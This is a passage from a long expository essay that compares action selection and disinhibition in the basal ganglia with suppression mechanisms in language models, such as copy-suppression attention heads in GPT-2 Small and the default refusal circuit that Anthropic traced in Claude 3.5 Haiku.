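Even if disinhibition releases movements, the choice between them could happen elsewhere, as Thura and Cisek (2017) argued in *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment*. Monkeys watched tokens jump one at a time from a central circle to either of two targets, and reached for the target they expected to end up with more tokens. They could wait to see more tokens jump or save time by guessing early, so the researchers could separate weighing the evidence from committing to a choice.

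Activity in premotor and motor cortex followed the changing evidence, but activity in the two segments of the globus pallidus reflected a growing urgency to respond. Pallidal activity also confirmed the choice of target after it had emerged in the cortex.

This is a serious problem for the 2007 model. Its output tracks the probability that each action is correct, so it should change with every token. Humphries cites studies that found evidence-related signals elsewhere in the basal ganglia, in the striatum, which could be used to defend the model. But it would be odd for a circuit to compute these probabilities and then leave them out of its output.

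In simulation, the same circuit can both select actions and control urgency. Yu, Verstynen and Rubin (2025), in *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course*, simulated 300 versions of the circuit, each making 50 choices between two options. The indirect pathway and a feedback route from the pallidum to the striatum shaped deliberation, while the direct pathway drove commitment to a choice. In fast decisions, the amount of evidence required fell early. The simulation does not explain why the monkeys' pallidal neurons did not follow the evidence.

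Another test is to block the output of the basal ganglia. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* (Topalidou, Kase et al., 2018) describes a task in which monkeys chose between two symbols, one rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%. Before some sessions, the researchers injected muscimol into the internal segment of the globus pallidus to silence it. An earlier experiment by the same group had shown that monkeys with this segment silenced could still choose between symbols whose values they already knew. In the model, the whole loop through the basal ganglia is necessary while the values are unfamiliar, but competition within the cortex is enough once the animal has learned them.

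The model also predicted that an animal with blocked basal ganglia output would choose at random between unfamiliar symbols while its striatum kept learning from the rewards. Topalidou and colleagues report that experiments with monkeys confirmed this hidden learning. The basal ganglia could therefore help the cortex learn a choice that it can later make without them.

Frank's model already allowed for such a transfer. The result is harder to reconcile with Bogacz and Gurney's model, which they limited to well-practised tasks, the kind the monkeys could perform without this output. But their theory is about making the fastest possible decision, so an animal that chose correctly but more slowly would not refute it. The injections also left the other output nucleus, in the substantia nigra, untouched.

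Topalidou and colleagues note that surgeons can relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease by damaging or disrupting the output of the basal ganglia, with little effect on patients' thinking. If every choice had to pass through that output, we would expect the surgery to do much more harm. A faulty signal from the basal ganglia may cause more trouble than no signal at all.

Other experiments suggest that the basal ganglia also shape the details of movements. In *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills*, Dhawale and colleagues (2021) trained rats to produce complex movement patterns. Recordings and lesions showed that the motor region of the striatum was crucial for generating the details of these patterns, even without input from the motor cortex. According to Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*,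 a later study of rats found that the dorsolateral striatum was essential for a learned task but not for walking or grooming. Its neurons were active during both kinds of behaviour, though in completely different patterns, so activity there during a movement does not prove that the striatum controls the movement.

Basal ganglia output also carries details of movement. Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, recorded output neurons in rats during runs of about 7 seconds and forelimb movements of 3 to 10 centimetres that took a fraction of a second. In both tasks, firing rates mainly followed position and velocity. The neurons adjusted their range to the task, so the same rise in firing could represent a large change in speed during a run and a small one during a forelimb movement.

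Graded output is compatible with the robot model, whose gates could open partway, but control over the shape of a movement requires more. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* (Kim, Hamade and colleagues, 2017) extended the two-pathway model to a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The circuit learned to combine up to 100 basic reaching movements. With slight changes, the classical model could then account for experiments in which people gradually adapt their movements to earn a reward. This extension keeps the circuit but changes its role from selecting one action from a short list to blending many small ones.

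### Rival accounts of the output

Humphries estimates that the regions receiving signals from the output part of a mouse's substantia nigra contain 13 to 154 times as many neurons as that part does. Each output neuron must therefore influence many targets, and using a separate one for every possible action seems inefficient.

He proposes that output neurons set weights on basis functions. A basis function is a fixed pattern that can be scaled and added to others to build more complicated patterns. Here, the pattern is the set of strengths with which one output neuron inhibits its targets, and the neuron's firing rate scales the whole pattern. If the vector *a* holds the firing rates and the matrix *D* holds the connection strengths, the inhibition across all targets is

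*f* = *Da*

Humphries illustrates this with eye movements. Suppose the colliculus has a grid of 20 by 20 possible gaze targets. One output neuron per target would require 400 neurons, but one per row and one per column would require only 40. If each neuron normally supplies 1 unit of inhibition (an invented number), every target receives 2. When the neurons for row 3 and column 5 pause, inhibition falls to 0 at the target where that row and column cross, and the eyes can move there.

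Pausing the column 5 neuron also reduces the inhibition of every other target in that column to 1. A competing target in row 9 might then become active. The row 9 neuron can prevent this by doubling its firing, which brings the inhibition of that target back to 2. In this scheme, increases in firing are as useful as pauses, and a single neuron's activity isn't enough to predict which action the animal will take.

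Humphries concludes that disinhibition is not the key to how the output works, but in his example the eyes still move because inhibition falls at one target. He replaces the idea that each action has its own output neurons, which matters a lot for interpreting recordings, but keeps the idea that a fall in inhibition releases an action. His proposal also leaves open how the basal ganglia arrive at the firing rates *a*, so a central selector could still compute them.

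Humphries argues that only one set of firing rates is likely to produce any given pattern of inhibition. This leads to a testable prediction that each neuron should behave almost identically whenever an animal repeats the same action. Falasconi and colleagues found reliable responses from trial to trial, which is consistent with this prediction, but a model with one channel per action would also predict them.

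The late-selection account in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience places the final choice outside the basal ganglia. Basal ganglia output adjusts many movement pathways at once, as a graphic equaliser adjusts many frequency bands, and circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord determine what the muscles do. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that a rat has about 30,000 of these output neurons on each side of the brain but only hundreds of muscles, which leaves plenty of capacity for separate, graded signals.

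In recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze, some neurons in the ventromedial striatum responded to a click at the start of the trial and others responded around the time of the reward. None responded to the sound that signaled which way to turn. These neurons may help commit the animal to a goal, but they do not seem to determine which arm of the maze it enters.

Late selection fits the evidence for graded output well, but unless it can explain how downstream circuits prevent incompatible movements, it only moves the selection problem to those circuits. The brainstem region that Prescott suggested for infant rats is one candidate for this role. O'Reilly and colleagues also don't apply the account equally across the basal ganglia. They think the ventral and medial parts make more discrete decisions about goals, while the dorsolateral part adjusts movements by degrees.

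Paul Cisek goes further in *Making decisions through a distributed consensus* (2012), arguing that possible actions compete in the regions of cortex that guide movement, while other regions, including the basal ganglia, bias the competition. The regions influence one another in both directions, so when one starts to favour an action, that preference can spread until they all favour it. No region has to receive signals for every possible action. This explains why monkeys can still choose after losing some basal ganglia output, and why activity in the cortex can track the evidence when activity in the pallidum doesn't.

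A distributed account is hard to test because it can explain activity in almost any region during a choice. It is easier to test if it predicts that silencing a single region will bias or slow decisions without abolishing them, and that different regions will have the most influence in different tasks. The experiments on blocked output fit the first prediction for familiar choices. Topalidou and colleagues expect random choices between unfamiliar symbols, which fits less well because losing one region's output would then remove the preference altogether.

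### What stands of the 1999 proposal

Tonic inhibition is well established, since researchers on every side of the dispute record basal ganglia output neurons that are inhibitory and fire constantly. The assumption that these neurons inhibit all actions equally at rest is less certain, because Humphries' equation gives equal inhibition only if the connections to each target happen to have the same total strength.

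Release by disinhibition has good support for eye and orienting movements, and growing support for forelimb movements, provided that the account includes active suppression of other movements. The main result it can't yet explain comes from Ruan and Yin's excitation experiments. Disinhibition may also be more widespread than the 1999 proposal assumed. *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub* (2026) describes neurons that run from the external pallidum directly to a brainstem region and stop firing when an animal starts to walk or run. Stimulating D2 cells, which inhibit these neurons, triggered locomotion. D2 cells can therefore release an action as well as oppose one, and can do so without the standard output nuclei.

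The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that the basal ganglia are the brain's central selector. They receive signals from most of the brain and are well placed to compare unfamiliar options, but familiar choices can go ahead without part of their output, and walking and grooming don't require the dorsolateral striatum. They seem to be one important participant in selection, with a special role in learning, rather than something every choice depends on. Showing that a structure releases actions by lifting inhibition therefore doesn't show that it is a central selector, and the same is true of a language model component that switches off a default.

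Winner-take-all is the weakest of the four claims as a general rule. It fits choices between mutually exclusive options, such as where to look next, but output neurons change their firing by degrees and control many parts of a movement together. Even the robot's circuit selected less cleanly when strong competitors were closely matched.

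## Attention heads that lower the score of a likely word

Disputes about the basal ganglia persist partly because researchers can record only some of the neurons and know only some of the connections. In GPT-2 Small, they can read every weight and change any activation, so they can check whether one component subtracts from another's signal or blocks it.

### Two suppressors in one sentence

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They checked whether the circuit alone behaves like the full model, whether it omits anything important and whether it includes anything unnecessary. The results supported their account but exposed gaps in it.

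Two of the classes suppress names. The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of "Mary", the correct answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Name Mover Heads divide 3 units of support between the names in proportion to their attention to each. Without the S-Inhibition Heads, they would attend to both names equally and add 1.5 to each logit. With them, "Mary" gets 2.7 and "John" gets 0.3. The negative heads then subtract 1 from "Mary", which leaves 1.7. Removing the S-Inhibition Heads would move support from "Mary" back to "John", because those heads shift the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John". The negative heads only subtract from the logit for "Mary", so removing them would return "Mary" to 2.7 and leave "John" at 0.3.

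Short summaries of the circuit can hide this difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls the S-Inhibition Heads "responsible for suppressing the wrong" name, which is right about the result but could suggest that the heads subtract from that name's score. It also reports that GPT-2 Small was 79.7% accurate on the task, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, probably because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model scored the right name above the wrong one.

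McDougall and colleagues explained the negative heads by studying one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. They concluded that the head lowers the score of almost any word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. The correct answer in the naming task is such a word, so the head works against it and looks like a defect, though it doesn't lower the score enough to change the model's top prediction.

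A test with random tokens supports this explanation. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, they raise the score of "B" after the next "A". Other heads lower it. When McDougall and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a repeated string of random tokens, head 10.7 lowered this score more than any other head did. It also had the strongest negative effect in the naming task. Random tokens contain no people and no grammar, so the head's behaviour can't be specific to names.

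### "All's fair in love and", step by step

McDougall and colleagues call the mechanism copy suppression and divide it into three steps: earlier components predict a second "love", head 10.7 attends to the first one, and the head then lowers the logit of "love".

The second step works because an attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" contains a partial prediction of "love". Head 10.7 turns that prediction into a query that matches the key of the word "love".

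The head therefore acts only when a word is both likely and already in the text. "War" has not appeared, so the head cannot attend to it, and "war" becomes more likely when the head lowers the score of "love". The same thing happens in a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the head helps the model continue with "passwords" instead of a third "Adobe".

### How much of the head this explains

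Two of the figures for copy suppression come from the head's weights, without running the model on real text. To test the third step, the researchers calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token, and repeated this for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.2%.

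To test the second step, they calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting one particular token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 Small uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors. A control that used input representations for both the query and the key gave a weaker match, which counts against that explanation. The setup is still idealised, because a real query contains much more than one prediction.

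The third figure, 76.9%, measures behaviour on web text. The researchers removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those same tokens' logits. They then measured how far this changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

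1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the whole head averaged out)

If replacing the head's output with its average changed the predictions by 0.100 and the reduced version changed them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the share explained by copy suppression rose to 88.1%.

This is an unusually complete account of one component, but it covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. The researchers found that most of the head's effect on the model's accuracy was direct, and the rest went through later components. They also did not determine exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

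### When a removed head is hardly missed

Copy suppression complicates the common practice of measuring what a component does by removing it. If a researcher removes the heads that copy a name, the suppression head subtracts less from that name's score, which offsets part of the drop. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for damage to earlier ones.

Suppose the Name Mover Heads raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 and the negative heads lower it by 1, for a total of 2. If the Name Mover Heads are removed, the negative heads have no prediction to respond to and subtract nothing, so the total is 0. The logit falls by 2, although the removed heads contributed 3. If backup heads also start to copy the name and add 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5.

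In this example, the negative heads account for 1 of the 2.5 units of repair, or 40%. McDougall and colleagues calculated the real share in the same way. They ablated the three Name Mover Heads and measured the change in each later head's contribution to the difference between the two names' logits. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total repair.

When the Name Mover Heads predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less. Without that prediction, the backup heads attend to the name and raise its logit. The researchers could partly explain the negative heads' behavior by the predicted word in the residual stream. Removing that word from the signal hardly affected most of the backup heads, so something else in the Name Mover Heads' output must control them.

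Self-repair also occurs between the suppressing heads. If head 10.7 is removed, the repeated word remains likely in the next layer, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual. An experimenter who removed only one of these heads would therefore underestimate how much the model relies on copy suppression. An experimenter who removed the Name Mover Heads and saw the negative heads suppress less might think that the two groups had been working together.

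### Pushing the leader down

In Redgrave and colleagues' account of the basal ganglia, positive feedback supports the action that is currently winning, which moves the competition towards a decision. A copy suppression head instead lowers the score of the leading word if that word appeared earlier in the text, which keeps the competition more open. For example, if two candidate words have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Adding 1 to its logit raises this to 95%, while subtracting 1 lowers it to 73%.

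Head 10.7 provides feedback only in a loose sense, because it can't make the earlier components copy less and can only correct the total after they have added to it. The basal ganglia models contain real negative feedback, through the external pallidum, but it does not act specifically on the leading action.

A model can benefit from lowering the score of a word that is probably right. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 99% and the only alternative 1%, but the first word is right only 90% of the time. Its average penalty is about 0.47. If an attention head subtracts 2.4 from the first word's score, or logit, the probability falls to 90% and the average penalty to about 0.33. The model still predicts the same word, but it is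 better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model more confident, while head 10.7 and two other negative heads spread probability over more words and reduce overconfidence. They are cautious about concluding that the heads exist for this reason. The heads might instead cancel crude copying by earlier components, with better calibration as a side effect. They might also counteract a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises in models that use the same vectors at the input and the output. Pythia models don't share these vectors but still show copy suppression, though more weakly, so this tendency can't fully explain it.

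*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which one head copies numbers into the sorted list and another attends to the same numbers and lowers their scores. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the effect of the copying head, which remains dominant. A network can evidently learn opposing components without one responding to the other, which makes it harder to see copy suppression as the correction of an earlier mistake.

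### Beyond GPT-2 Small

The detailed account of copy suppression is an early result from a model with about 124 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test of the attention step on every head in GPT-2 Medium, which is roughly three times as large. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three with the strongest negative effect in the naming task. The researchers say they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

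Training history offers evidence about why suppressing heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether negative heads appear together with copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed groups of heads through the training of models with 160 million parameters, on a similar naming task. At each stage, the researchers replaced a group's output with its output on a different prompt and checked whether the model did better or worse. Copying heads were already harming performance at training step 1,800, when the model scored below chance. The suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000.

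This order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to crude copying. But the researchers chose the suppressing heads because they were useful in the mature model, so other heads might have suppressed the wrong name earlier. The chosen heads may also work differently from the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, because they helped with the task, whereas the negative heads lower the score of the correct name.

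It is also unclear whether suppressors act differently on false statements than on true ones. If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, the model can either copy "Rome" or recall "Paris". Earlier research credited certain heads with helping the model recall facts by suppressing the false word. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, that these heads suppress copying whether or not the statement is true, so they would also work against "Paris" if the prompt had said Paris. The paper found signs that the heads have only a limited ability to single out false statements, and it points to head 10.7's general effect on repetition. Suppression of this kind depends on how a word became likely rather than on whether it is the better answer.

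### An answer removed, and nothing in its place

Lowering only the logit of the most likely word always makes the other candidates more probable, because softmax probabilities sum to one. Suppression earlier in the network may not help the other candidates. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025; extended June 2026) reports experiments that show what can happen instead in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

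The experiments tried to exchange one answer for another. For example, the model correctly gave Indianapolis as the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. The researchers multiplied the contributions of the features for Indiana and its capital by −2, and those for Minnesota and its capital by 20. In this case the model switched to Saint Paul. They repeated the procedure on other kinds of question, and compared the chosen features with random ones of the same number from the same layers:

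| Subject of the question | Original answer gone: chosen features | Intended answer appears: chosen features | Original answer gone: random features | Intended answer appears: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

In 63% of the trials with US states, the original answer disappeared but the intended one did not appear. The model usually produced generic or incoherent text instead. For US states, random features removed the original answer almost as often as the chosen features did, and in the other three subjects they removed it more often. Enough disruption will therefore remove an answer, but producing a particular one requires features that represent it.

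This is compatible with the arithmetic of softmax, although the two seem to conflict. The interventions acted on features that several possible answers may depend on, so they could weaken the runner-up along with the leader. Probability then goes to the words that still have support, which may be bland or meaningless.

The experiments don't show how often the model's own second choice would replace its first, because the researchers promoted an answer they had chosen. Their amplification alone was also strong enough to garble some outputs. When they used the best subset of features and the best strength for each pair of states, the intended answer appeared in 72.8% of cases. Still, removing a model's preferred answer may not produce a coherent second choice.

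### A dog that suppresses a cat

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes a feature that may suppress a rival concept in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text prompts by removing noise in several steps. The feature is most active on the word "dog" and has negative connections leading towards a feature for cats. Mazur and colleagues suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

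The researchers tested this on 12 scenes with three random starting points each, and the judges did not know which change had produced each image. Reversing the suspected suppressor on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both at lower strengths replaced the dog with a cat in 13 images (36%).

In the first of these results, lifting the suppression of cats isn't enough, because a prompt about a dog does little to make the model draw a cat. This is so even though the experiment did more than lift the suppression, since reversing a negative contribution makes it positive. For the same reason, the successful combination is not a clean case of disinhibition.

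Mazur and colleagues also point out that the combined experiment used different strengths from the separate ones, so it does not isolate the suppressor's contribution. The results do not establish mutual inhibition either, because that would require a matching feature through which cats suppress dogs, and the experiments tested only one direction.

### Words left unsaid

Users and developers often suppress a topic by telling the model to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) investigated whether the topic also disappears inside the model. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more.

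They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. The prompts covered 17 concepts and 136 contexts. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept from the model's internal activity. A prohibited concept was easier to detect than one the prompt had never raised, but generally harder than one the model was told to include. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT when the instruction described the prohibited concept without naming it.

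Part of this is unsurprising, because a model has to process an instruction to follow it. The average over all positions in the text includes the forbidden words, so a probe could succeed by recognising them. At the last position alone, the difference from a prompt without the concept was largest in the early layers and then shrank, so later layers may weaken the concept without erasing it. The indirect instructions rule out a simple match to the forbidden word, but "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still describes a polar bear.

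With the instruction, the forbidden words appeared in none of the outputs, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't raise the concept. The wording of the outputs was still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than in that baseline, by 0.012 on the researchers' similarity scale. The evidence is correlational, so the remaining activity could help the model avoid the word, make related words more likely, or do neither.

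These results don't distinguish subtraction from a closed gate, because the word could persist under either mechanism. Subtraction near the output leaves earlier activity intact. In the robot model of the basal ganglia, a closed gate blocks a losing action's command while the action's salience continues to reach the selector, so a probe would find the losing action too.

### What kind of suppressor head 10.7 is

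Head 10.7 partly passes the test for a shared component, one of the four tests for telling selection mechanisms apart. It reads a stream to which all the earlier components have written, and it can respond to almost any word they predict. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so earlier words compete for its attention, but this competition determines which word to suppress rather than which word should win. The head is not a central selector, because it cannot act on a candidate that has not yet appeared in the text and has no effect on the components that made the prediction.

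The head passes the test for modularity because an experimenter can remove it and leave the copying components intact. After the removal, the other negative head compensates for part of the loss.

Doubling the signal for the suppressed word isn't enough to show whether head 10.7 subtracts from that signal or gates it. The head tends to attend more to a word when the model predicts it more strongly, so its subtraction can grow with the signal. If it removed half of the signal it detected, a signal of 3 would leave 1.5 and a signal of 6 would leave 3, just as with a half-closed gate. But if the head's output is held fixed at a subtraction of 1.5, doubling the signal to 6 leaves 4.5, rather than the 3 that a half-closed gate would leave. The weights show that the head subtracts, since it adds a negative contribution to the residual stream and never scales the copying components' output. The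 S-Inhibition Heads come closer to gating.

The remaining test is whether a channel is shut by default, and in copy suppression it is not. The head lowers a word's score only once the model begins to predict that the word will be repeated. Removing the head would make some repetitions more likely, but it would not release a response from constant inhibition.

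## A refusal that is on by default and switched off by recognition

Head 10.7 subtracts only when the model is about to repeat a word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the refusal to answer factual questions is instead active from the start of a dialogue, and a familiar name turns it off.

### Two men called Michael

The refusal depends on the setting. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with nothing to mark it as a message to an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball". In the text a model first learns from, such sentences almost always continue with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable prediction. Anthropic's later training discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant, so in a dialogue its reply is an apology.

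The researchers traced the first word of the apology back through the model and found two pathways. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, the "can't answer" features promote the apology. Features that respond to almost any dialogue with an assistant activate the "can't answer" features directly, even without evidence that the question is hard.

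A group of "unknown name" features adds to this activity, and it also seems to be on by default. The name's tokens and a general feature for first names are enough to activate it, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless other features indicate that it is familiar.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate the "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features and a general pathway triggered by the word "sport" then both support the answer "Basketball."

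Unlike tonic inhibition in the basal ganglia, which needs no particular trigger, the model's default refusal depends on signs that the text is a dialogue. Without those signs, the same network outputs "pickleball" instead of refusing.

### Interventions in both directions

Boosting the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin, but this doesn't by itself show that the boost only released an answer the refusal was holding back, because the boosted features might also have added support for that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features has the same effect. This is better evidence for release, because inhibiting those features removes the refusal without adding support for a sport.

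The released answer has nothing to do with Batkin. The circuit affects whether the model answers, and other parts of the model supply the answer, good or bad. Similarly, rats with a silenced substantia nigra turned towards anything that touched their whiskers.

The results were less clear in the other direction. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan dialogue, the model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse. The researchers list this among their unexpected results and do not explain it, but the "known answer" features may still have been suppressing the "can't answer" group.

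Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features much more than the original prompts did, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Some of their checks are weaker than they look. The intervention method fixes activity up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the traced circuit. They therefore give more weight to changes in what the model writes. Since their tracing worked well on only a minority of prompts, the refusal circuit may be tidier than most of what happens inside the model.

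### Recognition without knowledge

The same circuit may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-led the study, the model apologised.

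For Batson, none of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified were active. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When they inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

Anthropic calls this a misfire. The circuit responds to how familiar the name is, and a familiar name is poor evidence that the model can recall a particular paper. Weak recognition was enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible answer from what it had learned about Karpathy's field. This one example shows that switching off the refusal by mistake can cause hallucinations, but not how often it does.

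Training a model to refuse more often may not prevent this kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations whose internal states are specific to the subject of the question from those whose internal states are more uniform. A model trained to refuse the more uniform class refused only 28% of the subject-specific cases. Training on 1,000 subject-specific examples raised this to only 33% on new ones. The Karpathy citation plausibly belongs to the subject-specific class, because the answer drew on associations with him in particular.

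A model may answer a question despite other internal signs that the answer will be wrong. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked at questions that Google's chat model Gemma 2B answered instead of refusing. They found a feature whose activity before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same feature also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information.

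### The earlier finding in Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues built on the main result of the same 2024 paper, which was about recognition. In that paper, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only for one of the two groups.

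The best features worked for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", so it can't simply be responding to unusual words.

To see whether these features affect refusal, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

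Signs of an unfamiliar name therefore had a strong effect on refusal in Gemma but were not enough to cause it in Claude. This may be partly because most of the Gemma results come from questions about unknown entities, where little recognition opposes a refusal, whereas the failed attempt in Claude used Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues did make Gemma refuse a question about a famous basketball player, but they present this as an example, not as a measured refusal rate.

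They had found the features in the base model, which suggests that chat training later connected refusal to an existing detector. But their experiments did not establish the arrangement reported in Claude, where refusal is on by default and recognition inhibits it.

### Other models and other defaults

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Claude circuit in another model. The closest parallel is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers added the activity pattern for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. When the model detects an injection, a varied group of "evidence carrier" features has suppressed the gate features.

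The base model shows no such circuit. It reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false reports fell almost to zero only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training can evidently install a default "no" that contrary evidence turns off, as it seems to have done in Claude. Despite their name, the gate features promote a competing answer, which does not by itself block a pathway.

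Other models seem to lean towards answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. For each question they calculated a margin:

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins a refusal to guess

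The margin's sign predicts whether the model will answer (positive) or say something like "Insufficient evidence" (negative), and it matched the full response 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

Support for answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the margin in favour of answering turned sharply negative only after that point. In these models, a late push towards refusal has to overcome the support for an answer, and it often fails, whereas Claude refuses by default unless recognition overcomes the refusal.

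The researchers then amplified the abstention-promoting components by up to a factor of three. The rate of answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these components by a factor of 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. By contrast, amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

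Removing the components that promote answering changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, which doesn't fit a simple contest between components that promote answering and components that promote abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components that promote answering also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. They classified each component by the difference between its contributions to the two kinds of question, so a component classed as promoting answering can still oppose an answer to an unanswerable question.

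These questions involve a missing document, whereas Lindsey and colleagues asked about unfamiliar names. Still, a hallucination that occurs because the refusal is too weak to prevent an answer needs a different remedy from one that occurs because recognition has wrongly switched the refusal off.

Detecting an unfamiliar entity does not always make a model more likely to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, yet lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. Asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model strongly favoured repeating "Nor", the start of the name. The paper attributes the failure mainly to this copying, which is the reverse of copy suppression. For invented entities, the rest of the signal was typically about 12 times as large as the part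 that carried the detection.

### Removing a rival or opening a gate

Disinhibition in the basal ganglia requires two inhibitory links in series. Lindsey and colleagues found the first link in Claude, where "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer" features. They did not report the second, in which the "can't answer" features would inhibit the features that promote an answer.

They say instead that in the Batkin dialogue the apology "outvoted" the pathway that promotes a sport. That pathway was still adding to the scores of sports when the model apologised. The only known substitute for the missing link is softmax, which makes every other word less probable when the apology's score rises. In the robot version of the brain model, by contrast, a command behind a closed gate had no effect, however strong it was.

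This evidence suggests that recognition leads the model to answer "Basketball" by removing most of the support for the competing apology. The route to "Basketball" was already open.

But the tracing method could have missed a gate. It holds attention patterns fixed from the original run, so it can't reveal a feature that works by changing what attention heads attend to. Ferrando and colleagues found such an effect in Gemma. Some heads in the later layers copy facts from an entity's name to the end of the question, and they attend more to the names of known entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it.

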